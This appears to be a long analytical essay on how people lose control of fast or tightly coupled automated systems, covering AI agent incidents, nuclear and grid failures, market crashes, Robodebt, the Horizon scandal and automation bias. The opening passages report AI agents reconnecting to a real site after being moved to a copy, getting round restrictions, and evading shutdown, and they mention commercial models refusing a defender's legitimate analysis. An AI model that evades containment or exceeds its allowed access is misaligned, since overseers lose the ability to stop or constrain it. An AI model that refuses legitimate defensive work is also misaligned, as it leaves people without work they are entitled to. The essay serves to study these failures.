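Epoch AI noticed the agents on its website while they were still active. It set up a channel for them to message its staff and prepared a test page to see what they would do. According to AndreyEx, the agents sent 487 messages through the channel and 36,411 requests to the test page within three hours. That is more than three requests a second, far too many for a person to read, though software could easily count them.

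Trajectory Labs gave its agents a task it knew was impossible, to see how they would behave, and repeatedly told them never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents found the real one and reconnected to it. After the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried other ways in. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch relied on that account and could not confirm it.

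OpenAI also had to contain its agents more than once. It rebuilt the compromised service on 6 July, but agents got round the new restrictions within two days. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible for most of the attack, then found another version still in use on 29 July. In both cases OpenAI had the authority to switch the agents off, but it didn't know everywhere they were or everything they could reach.

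Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the events at OpenAI "significant loss of control events". He warned that similar ones could happen in financial markets, where many trading agents might act alike. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI clearly failed to constrain its agents in July, but it is less clear whether it could have stopped them, because its staff chose not to try on 27 June.

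The volume of past activity is now also a problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing tests going back to November 2025. According to Information Age, by early October the company was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had told over 100 organisations about incidents.

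Hugging Face also needed AI for its own investigation. Its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an attack. Finding and testing a suitable model during an emergency delays the response.

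## Is the cause tight coupling and feedback rather than speed?

The stock market crash of 2010 and the Slammer worm were both very fast, and in both, one event set off others, which set off more in turn. One school of accident research treats such links as the main cause of disasters in complex systems, and speed as secondary. If this school is right, slowing the machines down achieves little unless engineers also change how the parts affect one another.

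### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow put forward the best-known version of this theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He classed systems by whether they have tight coupling, meaning a lack of slack between parts, and complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see.

A university has complex interactions but loose coupling. A new rule in one department may unexpectedly upset another's timetable, but the staff have weeks to fix it. A dam has tight coupling but simple interactions. If it bursts, the water soon reaches the valley, and engineers know in advance roughly what it will do there. Perrow put nuclear power stations among the systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, where operators face failures they don't understand and can't pause.

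Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because he thought they followed from the design, even if they were rare. Engineers can test each part separately, but a plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, any of which might interact badly. Scharre draws on Perrow to argue that accidents in these systems may be unlikely but are inevitable given enough time.

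The claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds. Any system with a constant 1% chance of an accident each year, however simple it is, has a 63% chance of at least one in a century. A long safe record can't refute the theory either, because the accident may still come. Scharre himself notes that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. The theory is more useful for describing what to expect when an accident does happen, which is that several small failures combine and operators can't work out what is going on.

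### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In Scharre's account, which follows Perrow's, it began when moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied the reactor with cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this.

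The reactor then shut itself down. Its core still gave off heat, so the pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed again but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds.

The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes. They took two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one, almost 650 times as long as the first chain of failures lasted. By then a third of the water in the core had escaped. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not tell which of their instruments were wrong. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

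The first 13 seconds of the accident were too fast for any operator to interrupt, but much of what happened in them was the plant's automatic protection working properly, including the shutdown of the reactor. Water then kept escaping through the stuck valve for more than two hours, which was ample time for anyone who knew about the leak to stop it. The accident is therefore better evidence for the danger of complexity than of speed. Tight coupling still mattered, because the operators couldn't pause the plant while they tried to understand the problem, and the core kept heating up.

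### A runaway price with a three-day doubling time

Feedback can also run away slowly. The two Amazon sellers whose programs drove a textbook to over $23 million had a loop gain of about 1.268 per day, so the price doubled roughly every three days:

doubling time = time per round trip × ln 2 ÷ ln(loop gain) = 1 day × 0.693 ÷ 0.237 ≈ 2.9 days

Either seller could have noticed the runaway price and stopped it at any point over several weeks. The loop gain, or how much each round of responses amplified the last, determined whether there would be a runaway, while speed determined only how long people had to notice it. The same is true of automated weapons that return each other's fire.

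### When the correction arrives late

Feedback can also shrink an error, as when a helmsman steers a ship back on course. A loop of this kind goes wrong if the correction arrives too late. The simplest equation for it is:

x′(*t*) = −*k* × x(*t* − *τ*)

Here *x* is how many degrees the ship is off course at time *t*, *x′* is how fast that error is changing, *k* is the strength of the correction and *τ* is the delay. The ship turns towards its course at a rate that depends on the error *τ* seconds ago. The error dies away only if *k* × *τ* is less than π/2, or about 1.57.

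Suppose the ship has been pointing 10 degrees off course, and the helmsman turns it back at 0.05 degrees a second for each degree of error. Then *kτ* is 1 with a delay of 20 seconds and 2 with a delay of 40 seconds.

| Delays elapsed | Degrees off course, 20-second delay | Degrees off course, 40-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | −5 | −10 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 10 |
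| 5 | 1.6 | −26 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −7.8 |
| 7 | −1.0 | 38.6 |

With the shorter delay, the ship reaches its course after 20 seconds but keeps turning, because it is still responding to the old error. It overshoots by less each time and settles on its course. With the longer delay, each overshoot is larger than the one before, even though the helmsman follows the same rule.

At the boundary between the two cases, the ship swings from side to side by the same amount forever. The function x = cos(*kt*) satisfies the equation if *kτ* = π/2, and each full swing lasts four times the delay. The correction therefore arrives a quarter of a swing late, just late enough to stop it from reducing the error.

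Whether the system settles depends on the product of *k* and the delay, not on speed alone. The ship with the 40-second delay would settle if the helmsman corrected half as strongly. An electronic controller with a *k* of 500 per second and a delay of two milliseconds has a product of 1, so it behaves like the ship in the second column, only 10,000 times faster. Slow systems can also be unstable. A factory manager who changes production by half the error each month, using figures four months old, has a product of 2, so the swings in his stock will keep growing.

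The equation assumes that the error would stay the same if nobody corrected it. A bank run or a computer worm grows by itself, which adds a term:

x′(*t*) = *g* × x(*t*) − *k* × x(*t* − *τ*)

*g* is the rate at which the disturbance grows. The correction must now be stronger than the growth, and if *g* × *τ* is 1 or more, no strength of correction will steady the system. The delay therefore has to be shorter than about 1.4 doubling times, which is just over four days for the textbook and about 12 seconds for a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds. This limit applies to someone who keeps adjusting the system in proportion to the error. An off switch can be used later, because it works at any point before the harm is complete.

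### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting losses on shares by selling as prices fell. Suppose a fund worth $100 must never fall below $80. It keeps three times the $20 difference between those values in shares, so it holds $60 of shares and $40 of cash. If share prices drop by 10%, its shares are worth $54, the fund is worth $94 and the difference is $14. It may now hold only $42 of shares, so it must sell $12 of them.

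*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites estimates that investors managed $60–90 billion of shares under such formulas in 1987. If all the formulas had worked like the fund's in the example, a 10% fall in prices would have required $12–18 billion of sales. Those sales would have pushed prices down further, and the formulas would then have required more selling.

The loop gain depends on how much each sale lowers prices. Assume, for illustration, that selling $1 billion of shares lowers them by 0.5%.

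| Shares under the formula | Sales after a 1% fall | Loop gain | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| $90 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.9 | 10% |

With 50% more money, the total fall is four times as large. The calculation is crude, since the funds would have had less to sell as they sold, but it does not depend on how quickly they traded.

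US share prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The presidential task force that investigated the crash estimated that the formulas had called for at least $12 billion of sales by then, and that the funds had made less than $4 billion. The funds therefore began Monday with a large backlog of sales. The Dow lost almost a quarter of its value that day.

Mint gives the popular account, in which computers programmed to sell turned a correction into a crash. A shared rule explains the crash better than machine speed does. The computers worked out how much to sell, but people still did much of the trading by shouting orders in Chicago's futures pits. The crash lasted a whole trading day and came after three days of warning.

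The pace of selling still mattered relative to the pace of buying. Investors who thought shares were now cheap needed time to raise money and to judge whether the sellers knew something they didn't. If the funds had spread the same sales over a month, more of these investors might have bought. Portfolio insurance also can't be the whole explanation, because share prices fell sharply in countries where hardly anybody used it.

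### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The final collapse took minutes, but the trouble had been building in Ohio for most of the afternoon.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | Alarm software fails in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company |
| 3:05 | A high-voltage line sags into a tree and disconnects |
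| 3:32 | A second line does the same |
| 3:41 | A third line does the same |
| 4:06 | Another major line, overloaded by now, disconnects |
| 4:13 | The cascade is largely over |

FirstEnergy's operators didn't know for more than an hour that their alarms had failed. They took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong, and gave little weight to phone calls from neighbouring companies that had noticed trouble.

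Meanwhile each lost line shifted its load onto the rest. If five lines share a load equally and one disconnects, each of the other four carries 25% more. The next loss adds 33% to each of the remaining three, and the one after that adds 50% to each of the last two. The grid was much more complicated, but the same arithmetic helps explain why a failure that develops slowly for an hour can finish in minutes.

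The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that the operators could have prevented the cascade by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06. They had nearly two hours to do this from when the alarms failed, and an hour from when the first line was lost. After 4:06 the cascade moved too fast for anyone to plan a response.

In its last seven minutes, the 2003 blackout spread too fast for anyone to stop. Before that, the operators had time to act but lacked information. Tight coupling explains how an Ohio company's problem reached New York and Toronto, whose operators had done nothing to cause it.

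### Fast systems that stay safe

Speed alone is not enough to take control away from people, as anti-lock brakes show. A computer senses that a wheel is about to lock and releases and reapplies the brake many times a second, far faster than the driver could. Drivers keep more control of the car as a result, because they can still steer while braking hard.

The brakes are safe partly because the computer's delay is so short that a strong correction doesn't overshoot. The task is also narrow, and engineers can predict how the system will behave on most surfaces. If the electronics fail, the car normally still has ordinary brakes.

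Power grids depend on another fast device, the protective relay. It measures the current and voltage on a line and, if it detects a short circuit, triggers a switch that disconnects the line, often within a tenth of a second. A person would be far too slow to protect the equipment.

Relays nevertheless helped to spread the blackout of 2003. The line that failed at 4:06 was carrying so much current at such low voltage that the readings resembled a short circuit, though there was none, and its relay disconnected it. This pushed more power onto other lines, where other relays did the same. Each relay followed its settings and protected its own equipment, but together they broke up the grid. The relays were no faster that afternoon than on any other day, but the grid had no spare capacity left, so each disconnection overloaded something else.

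### Programs that act alike

Systems can also fail together without being physically connected. In a common-mode failure, a single event disables several parts that seemed independent. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators because they stood on low ground. Scharre thinks people have some protection against such failures. Thousands of copies of a program may well make the same mistake in the same way, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to.

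A set of experiments published by the European Central Bank tested whether AI investors would act alike. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to choose between taking their money out at once and staying in. An investor who left received 1. An investor who stayed received:

2 × *θ* × (50 − 1.25 × *W*) ÷ (50 − *W*)

*θ* is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1, and *W* is the number of others who leave. The 1.25 reflects the cost of selling the fund's assets in a hurry. If *θ* is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else leaves, exactly 1 when 20 others do, and only 0.79 when all 29 do. For any *θ* between 0.5 and 0.77, it makes sense to stay if all the others stay and to leave if they all leave.

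The first group of investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action pays better. They all left when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. When the researchers added a risk that the fund would pay nothing, the programs all left even when the economy was strong and staying paid more on average. Each time a program stayed and got nothing, it lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and then stayed too rarely to correct it. Researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

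The second group was 30 copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions. They still acted differently in the middle range. Some assumed that the others would stay, some assumed they would leave, and some treated both as equally likely. The copies reasoned alike only when the researchers gave each one a slightly different private estimate of *θ*. Every copy then assumed that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and followed the same rule.

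Speed plays no part in these results, because everybody makes one decision per round, at the same moment. The Q-learning programs were linked because they had all learned in the same way from the same kind of experience. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, points out that this coordination hurts the programs themselves, unlike the collusion found in other studies.

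In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) found collusion of that sort in simulated markets, where trading programs learned to earn more than competition would allow without any agreement, communication or intent. In slides for a central banking conference, Goldstein (2026) describes later experiments in which more forward-looking programs learned to buy together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, causing something like a crash. The model in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* also includes investors who follow price trends and arbitrageurs whose ability to trade against a bubble is limited. The strategy depends on both, because a bubble is profitable only if others join it and nobody has enough money to burst it.

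Language models may be less independent than the split in *Ex Machina* suggests. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had 15 copies of a model act as depositors in a bank over 12 rounds. The copies could not communicate, and each saw only its own position and the bank's state in the previous round. Across seven models, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs. In a similar test with a borrower whose debts fell due in stages, the borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 runs.

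The language models in *Ex Machina* decided only once, so they could not react to one another. In the simulated bank, each withdrawal forced a costly sale of assets and weakened the figures that the others saw in the next round. This feedback loop through a shared balance sheet could turn a few cautious withdrawals into a run. Fu and colleagues deliberately set up the bank so that it could either survive or fail, so the failure rate does not indicate how often real banks would collapse.

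Kohli simulated AI agents that manage the savings of many clients and run on a few underlying models. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules the agents shared, such as cutting holdings whenever prices become more volatile. Their shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, even though Kohli estimates that the agents' combined opinions vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Spreading the clients over more AI companies therefore made almost no difference to the worst falls. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and nobody has yet tested its findings on real clients.

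### How far the two explanations overlap

Tight coupling is partly a matter of time. Perrow wrote that one mark of a tightly coupled process is that nobody can delay it. Scharre describes slack as the time between events, together with people's freedom to use their judgement, bend rules or change what the system does. Anyone who blames an accident on tight coupling is therefore partly saying that people had too little time.

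Tight coupling is still different from a speed gap, because some kinds of slack work without anybody responding. A bank with more cash can meet withdrawals without selling assets, and a generator on higher ground stays dry whether or not the staff notice the flood. Speed and coupling can also vary separately. Anti-lock brakes act quickly but have few links to other systems, while the 1987 stock market crash spread through a trading rule that many investors shared, at the pace of traders shouting orders.

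Scharre uses each explanation for a different part of an accident. Complexity and coupling explain why failures start and spread, and damage potential explains how much harm follows. In the damage formula, coupling raises the rate of harm because one failure causes others. Complexity lengthens the response time because operators who don't understand what is happening may take hours to find the right correction or make things worse.

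Chin and colleagues also treat the problems as separate. They class late information, feedback loops in decision-making and badly timed action as failures of the control loop, but too little reaction time as a lack of capacity to deal with obstacles. FirstEnergy's operators had time to act but lacked the information. A supervisor with accurate information and a sound plan may still run out of time, like someone trying to block Slammer.

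### What would tell them apart

Suppose engineers slow down every part of a system by a factor of ten, including the people who supervise it. In the delay equation, a disturbance then grows at a tenth of the rate, but the response takes ten times as long, so *g* × *τ* stays the same and the same failure happens ten times more slowly. If the engineers slow down only the machines, *g* × *τ* falls to a tenth, and a system that nobody could steady may become manageable.

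In this model, the machines' speed matters only relative to the speed of the response. The mathematics of feedback therefore supports the argument that a speed gap can lead to lost control, but it counts against the idea that fast machines are dangerous in themselves.

Experiments could vary the pace and the links separately.

| Change | Result if the speed gap matters most | Result if coupling matters most |
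|---|---|---|
| Slow the machines, keep the links | People stop many more failures | Failures spread as far, but take longer |
| Keep the pace, loosen the links | Failures still outrun people | Failures stay small without help |
| Keep both, give people better information | Little change, since they still lack time | Some improvement, if they can see how the parts interact |

Fu and colleagues ran a test close to the one in the second row. They let depositors form coalitions whose members promised not to withdraw, and the simulation enforced the promise. The number of rounds (12) and the kind of depositors stayed the same, but the bank's failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Loosening the link between one withdrawal and the next prevented most of the failures without slowing anything down. Timing still mattered, because the promises worked best when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals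 began to prompt more withdrawals.

Kohli compared AI advisers that check every client's risk daily with older automated advisers that work from the same opinions but review each client once every 21 trading days. The worst falls that the daily advisers caused were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those the older advisers caused. However, the older advisers review different clients on different days, so they are both slower and less synchronised, and the comparison can't show which of these differences makes the falls smaller.

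His tests of possible remedies come closer to separating the effects of coupling and speed. Giving clients different trigger points loosens the coupling, because they don't all sell at once. Spreading each sale over several days slows the selling. Different trigger points worked better against rules that sell when prices become volatile, and slower sales worked better against rules that sell after a large loss. Combining both measures with an automatic limit on trading reduced the worst falls by 63%.

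In a cleaner test, the older advisers would all review their clients on the same day each month. If they then caused falls as large as the daily advisers do, synchronisation would be the likelier explanation, while smaller falls would suggest that the slower pace matters more.

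## Do people keep control when they have enough time?

People can lose control of slow systems too, so speed is not the whole problem. An Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments and a British accounting system both did harm for years, even though ministers, lawyers and courts had plenty of time to look into them.

### Robodebt, 2015–2019

In Australia, a person's welfare benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people declared with the figures employers gave the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and issued demands for repayment of any benefit that now looked too high.

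Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits. The software would spread that income evenly over 26 fortnights, counting A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. It would then calculate a debt the person doesn't owe.

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), shows that government lawyers pointed out the problem before the scheme began.

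| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services say averaging may not fit the law | The 2015 proposal to the cabinet doesn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 | Welfare groups and news media report wrong debts | Human Services pauses the scheme in January 2017, then restarts it |
| February 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells the head of Human Services that she is being misled | The scheme continues |
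| 2017 | A tax office director asks Human Services to "cease and desist" using its data | Human Services refuses |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors say in a draft that averaging is unlawful | Nobody finalises the draft or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agrees | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* gives the date of Taylor's email, and InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) quotes the tax office's email. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor and other public servants told the inquiry that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

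The January 2017 pause shows that Human Services could stop the scheme when it wanted to. The scheme restarted after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April that the system followed the law. An official at Social Services had misled him, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Ministers then cited his report against critics for more than two years.

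Members of a review tribunal also cancelled individual debts because averaging income could not prove that people owed them. Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so others with the same problem could not easily learn of them. The government conceded only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019.

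The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation, which brought the scheme's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Some people went without food because of the debts, and some died by suicide.

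Investigators disagree about how much of this was deliberate. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in the 2015 proposal could have believed it no longer relied on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had intentionally misled others, but cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister. It concluded that Morrison had relied on his department's advice. On either view, the scheme's overseers had enough time, but they either had false information or did not want to act on what they knew.

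### Horizon and the subpostmasters

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran most branches had to make up any shortfall in their accounts from their own money. When Horizon wrongly showed that cash was missing, some paid money they did not owe, and others went to court accused of theft or false accounting.

About 1,000 people were convicted in the Post Office scandal, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, which cites the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025. The article dates the wrongful convictions from 1999 to 2015, while Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* dates the prosecutions from 2000 to 2013. Over either period, the courts convicted an average of one or two people a week. A criminal case takes months, so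 investigators, lawyers and judges had time to examine each one.

Subpostmasters reported problems early. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, disputed Horizon's figures soon after it was installed, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported defects in the system. More than 500 subpostmasters then sued and settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. In December 2019, 16 years after Bates lost his branch, the High Court ruled that Horizon's defects could cause false shortfalls.

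The slow pace may even have made the pattern harder to see. Each subpostmaster saw only one set of accounts, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office and Fujitsu could see complaints from across the country. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some senior and more junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors. He wrote that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

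Courts were supposed to be an independent check, but since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters rarely had the technical records to provide that evidence. The Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it didn't have to convince an outside prosecutor first.

Putting things right has been slow too. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash convictions in bulk. It has cleared 611 convictions, but 2,434 people had yet to receive full redress, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early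 2028.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People can also lose control of a system that waits for their approval, if they approve whatever it proposes. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission. Both crew members died. The battery's computer had identified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the operators accepted the identification and fired.

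According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's operators could not see wider air traffic because some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

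The report also found that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. The case therefore partly supports the argument about speed. But the correction would have come from the computer, and an extra minute would have helped much less if it had kept classifying the aircraft as a missile.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. In *Army of None*, Scharre explains that the system had detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officers had the authority to hold fire, but they ordered the launchers to be made ready without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as the launchers were ready.

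### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. They said the Israeli military used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. Officers often checked little more than whether the person was a man. According to the officers, the military knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

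The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and the public has no records that would settle the dispute.

The officer said he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. If his account is accurate, the computer's speed did not force him to decide in 20 seconds. Fifty approvals at that pace take less than 17 minutes, so he could have spent ten times as long on each and still finished in under three hours. He probably had other work, but his superiors could have assigned more people or approved fewer targets.

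### Doctors with a faulty assistant

Automation bias may explain some of these approvals. It is hard to measure in war because investigators seldom know what the same person would have decided without the machine. An experiment can measure it by giving similar people the same cases and varying whether the machine's advice is good or bad.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to receive either the ordinary advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

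| | Ordinary advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 22 | 22 |
| Average diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% |

After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three cases with errors, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and had recently been taught to distrust the tool, but the time and training did not prevent the drop.

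The experiment doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it. It was also small, and it used written cases, which lack the consequences of treating real patients. The researchers gave everyone the same amount of time, so they could not test whether the errors would have done more damage if the doctors had been rushed.

Experience with a reliable system may make the problem worse. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and reviewed earlier research. They concluded that people supervise AI agents less carefully as the agents prove useful. Supervisors check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the older finding that people are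 bad at watching a display on which little happens.

### What people need besides time

A person with enough time to stop a failure still needs information about it, an understanding of what that information means, the authority to act, and the willingness to use that authority. In Robodebt and Horizon, different people met different requirements.

| | Information | Understanding | Authority | Willingness |
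|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleen Taylor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tribunal members | Yes | Yes | Only over single cases | Yes |
| The Ombudsman in 2017 | Incomplete | Partial | Could only recommend | Partial |
| Subpostmasters | Only their own accounts | Some suspected the software | No | Yes |
| Senior Post Office staff who knew of errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patriot operators on 23 March | Incomplete | No | Yes | Yes |

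Nobody in the table had all four, so more time might have changed little for any of them. The remedies also differ. Better instruments might have helped the Patriot operators, but the Post Office already had the information it needed.

Many of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are meant to get information to people with authority. The commission wanted managers to respond to feedback from front-line staff, and tribunals to publish important decisions. It also called for a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and for an independent body that could audit automated decisions. Another recommendation would require officials who receive a draft opinion from outside lawyers to have it finalised within three months or record why they decided not to.

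Willingness is harder to require by law. The Royal Commission said that the success of its proposals would depend on the government of the day, because those at the top set the culture of the public service.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers several of the same needs. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseers must be able to:

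- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision, although an overseer with 20 seconds could hardly do what Article 14 describes.

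The Pakistani experiment raises doubts about the second item on the list, because the doctors had been warned about unreliable advice and still followed some of it. An employer could meet the requirement with a training course and see little change in what its staff approve. A better test would be to occasionally insert known errors into the work and count how many the overseers catch.

The Act also would not have covered most of the cases described here. It excludes military systems. It treats the use of AI to reclaim welfare benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and Horizon was an accounting program.

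Article 14 might not have stopped Robodebt even if it had applied. An overseer who can override a wrong output protects one person at a time, as the tribunal did. The mistake was in the rule that produced every output, and only someone with authority over the whole scheme could change that rule.

### Hurry and rubber-stamping

A defender of the argument about speed can reply that these cases prove only that time is not sufficient. People also need information and courage to keep control, and they need time to use them. Petrov, for example, doubted the missile warning but needed time to telephone the radar operators.

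The defender can also argue that a demand for speed weakens the other conditions. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme was supposed to cover 866,857, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old rate. From September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week. It could reach that pace only by removing most human checks, so it used averaging in place of evidence of what people had earned.

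The people who approved the scheme were in a hurry too. The anti-corruption investigators blamed "a rushed and unrealistic timetable" and a manager who put unreasonable pressure on her staff. The proposal was one of 51 from Morrison's portfolio in that year's budget, and the investigators thought any minister working at that pace would tend to rely on officials' summaries. They concluded that independent legal advice would very likely have prevented the cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

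A machine can produce work faster than people can judge it, even if each decision waits for a signature. This is a stronger version of the argument than the claim that machines act too fast for human reflexes. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, slow the machine down, or accept that the signatures mean little. The third option usually costs the least, unless it leads to a lawsuit.

Pressure for speed explains the Horizon case much less well. The Post Office had years between the first complaints and the last prosecutions, and with one or two convictions a week, it didn't have to process cases in bulk. It could have suspended prosecutions while outside experts examined the software. Its managers insisted that Horizon's figures were right, and a slower system would not have changed their minds.

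## Do pauses, delays and automatic stops restore control?

If people lose control because machines act faster than they can respond, slowing or stopping the machines should restore it. Stock exchanges have tested this repeatedly, since most large ones have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far. These halts stop trading, but some traders sell sooner when they expect one, and a short pause does little to help when investors have already decided to sell.

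### Three kinds of brake

A brake can slow every action, halt the system when it reaches a limit, or restrict it in advance to actions people have agreed it may take at full speed. In the damage formula, slowing the system lowers its rate of action. A limit lowers the ceiling on harm, so damage stops at that ceiling even if nobody responds. Restricting the system to approved actions can lower the harm each one does or give people more time to undo it.

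The refund program from the earlier example wrongly paid out $50 twenty times a second, and the shop's staff needed ten minutes to stop it. The table adds hypothetical safeguards to this example.

| Brake | Rule | Loss | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $600,000 | – |
| Slow every action | Pay two refunds a second | $60,000 | Customers wait when the shop is busy |
| Halt at a limit | Stop after paying $10,000 in an hour | $10,000 | A busy hour of genuine refunds also stops the program |
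| Authorise in advance | Pay at full speed, but hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it | Nothing, if staff cancel in time | Every customer gets the money a day late |

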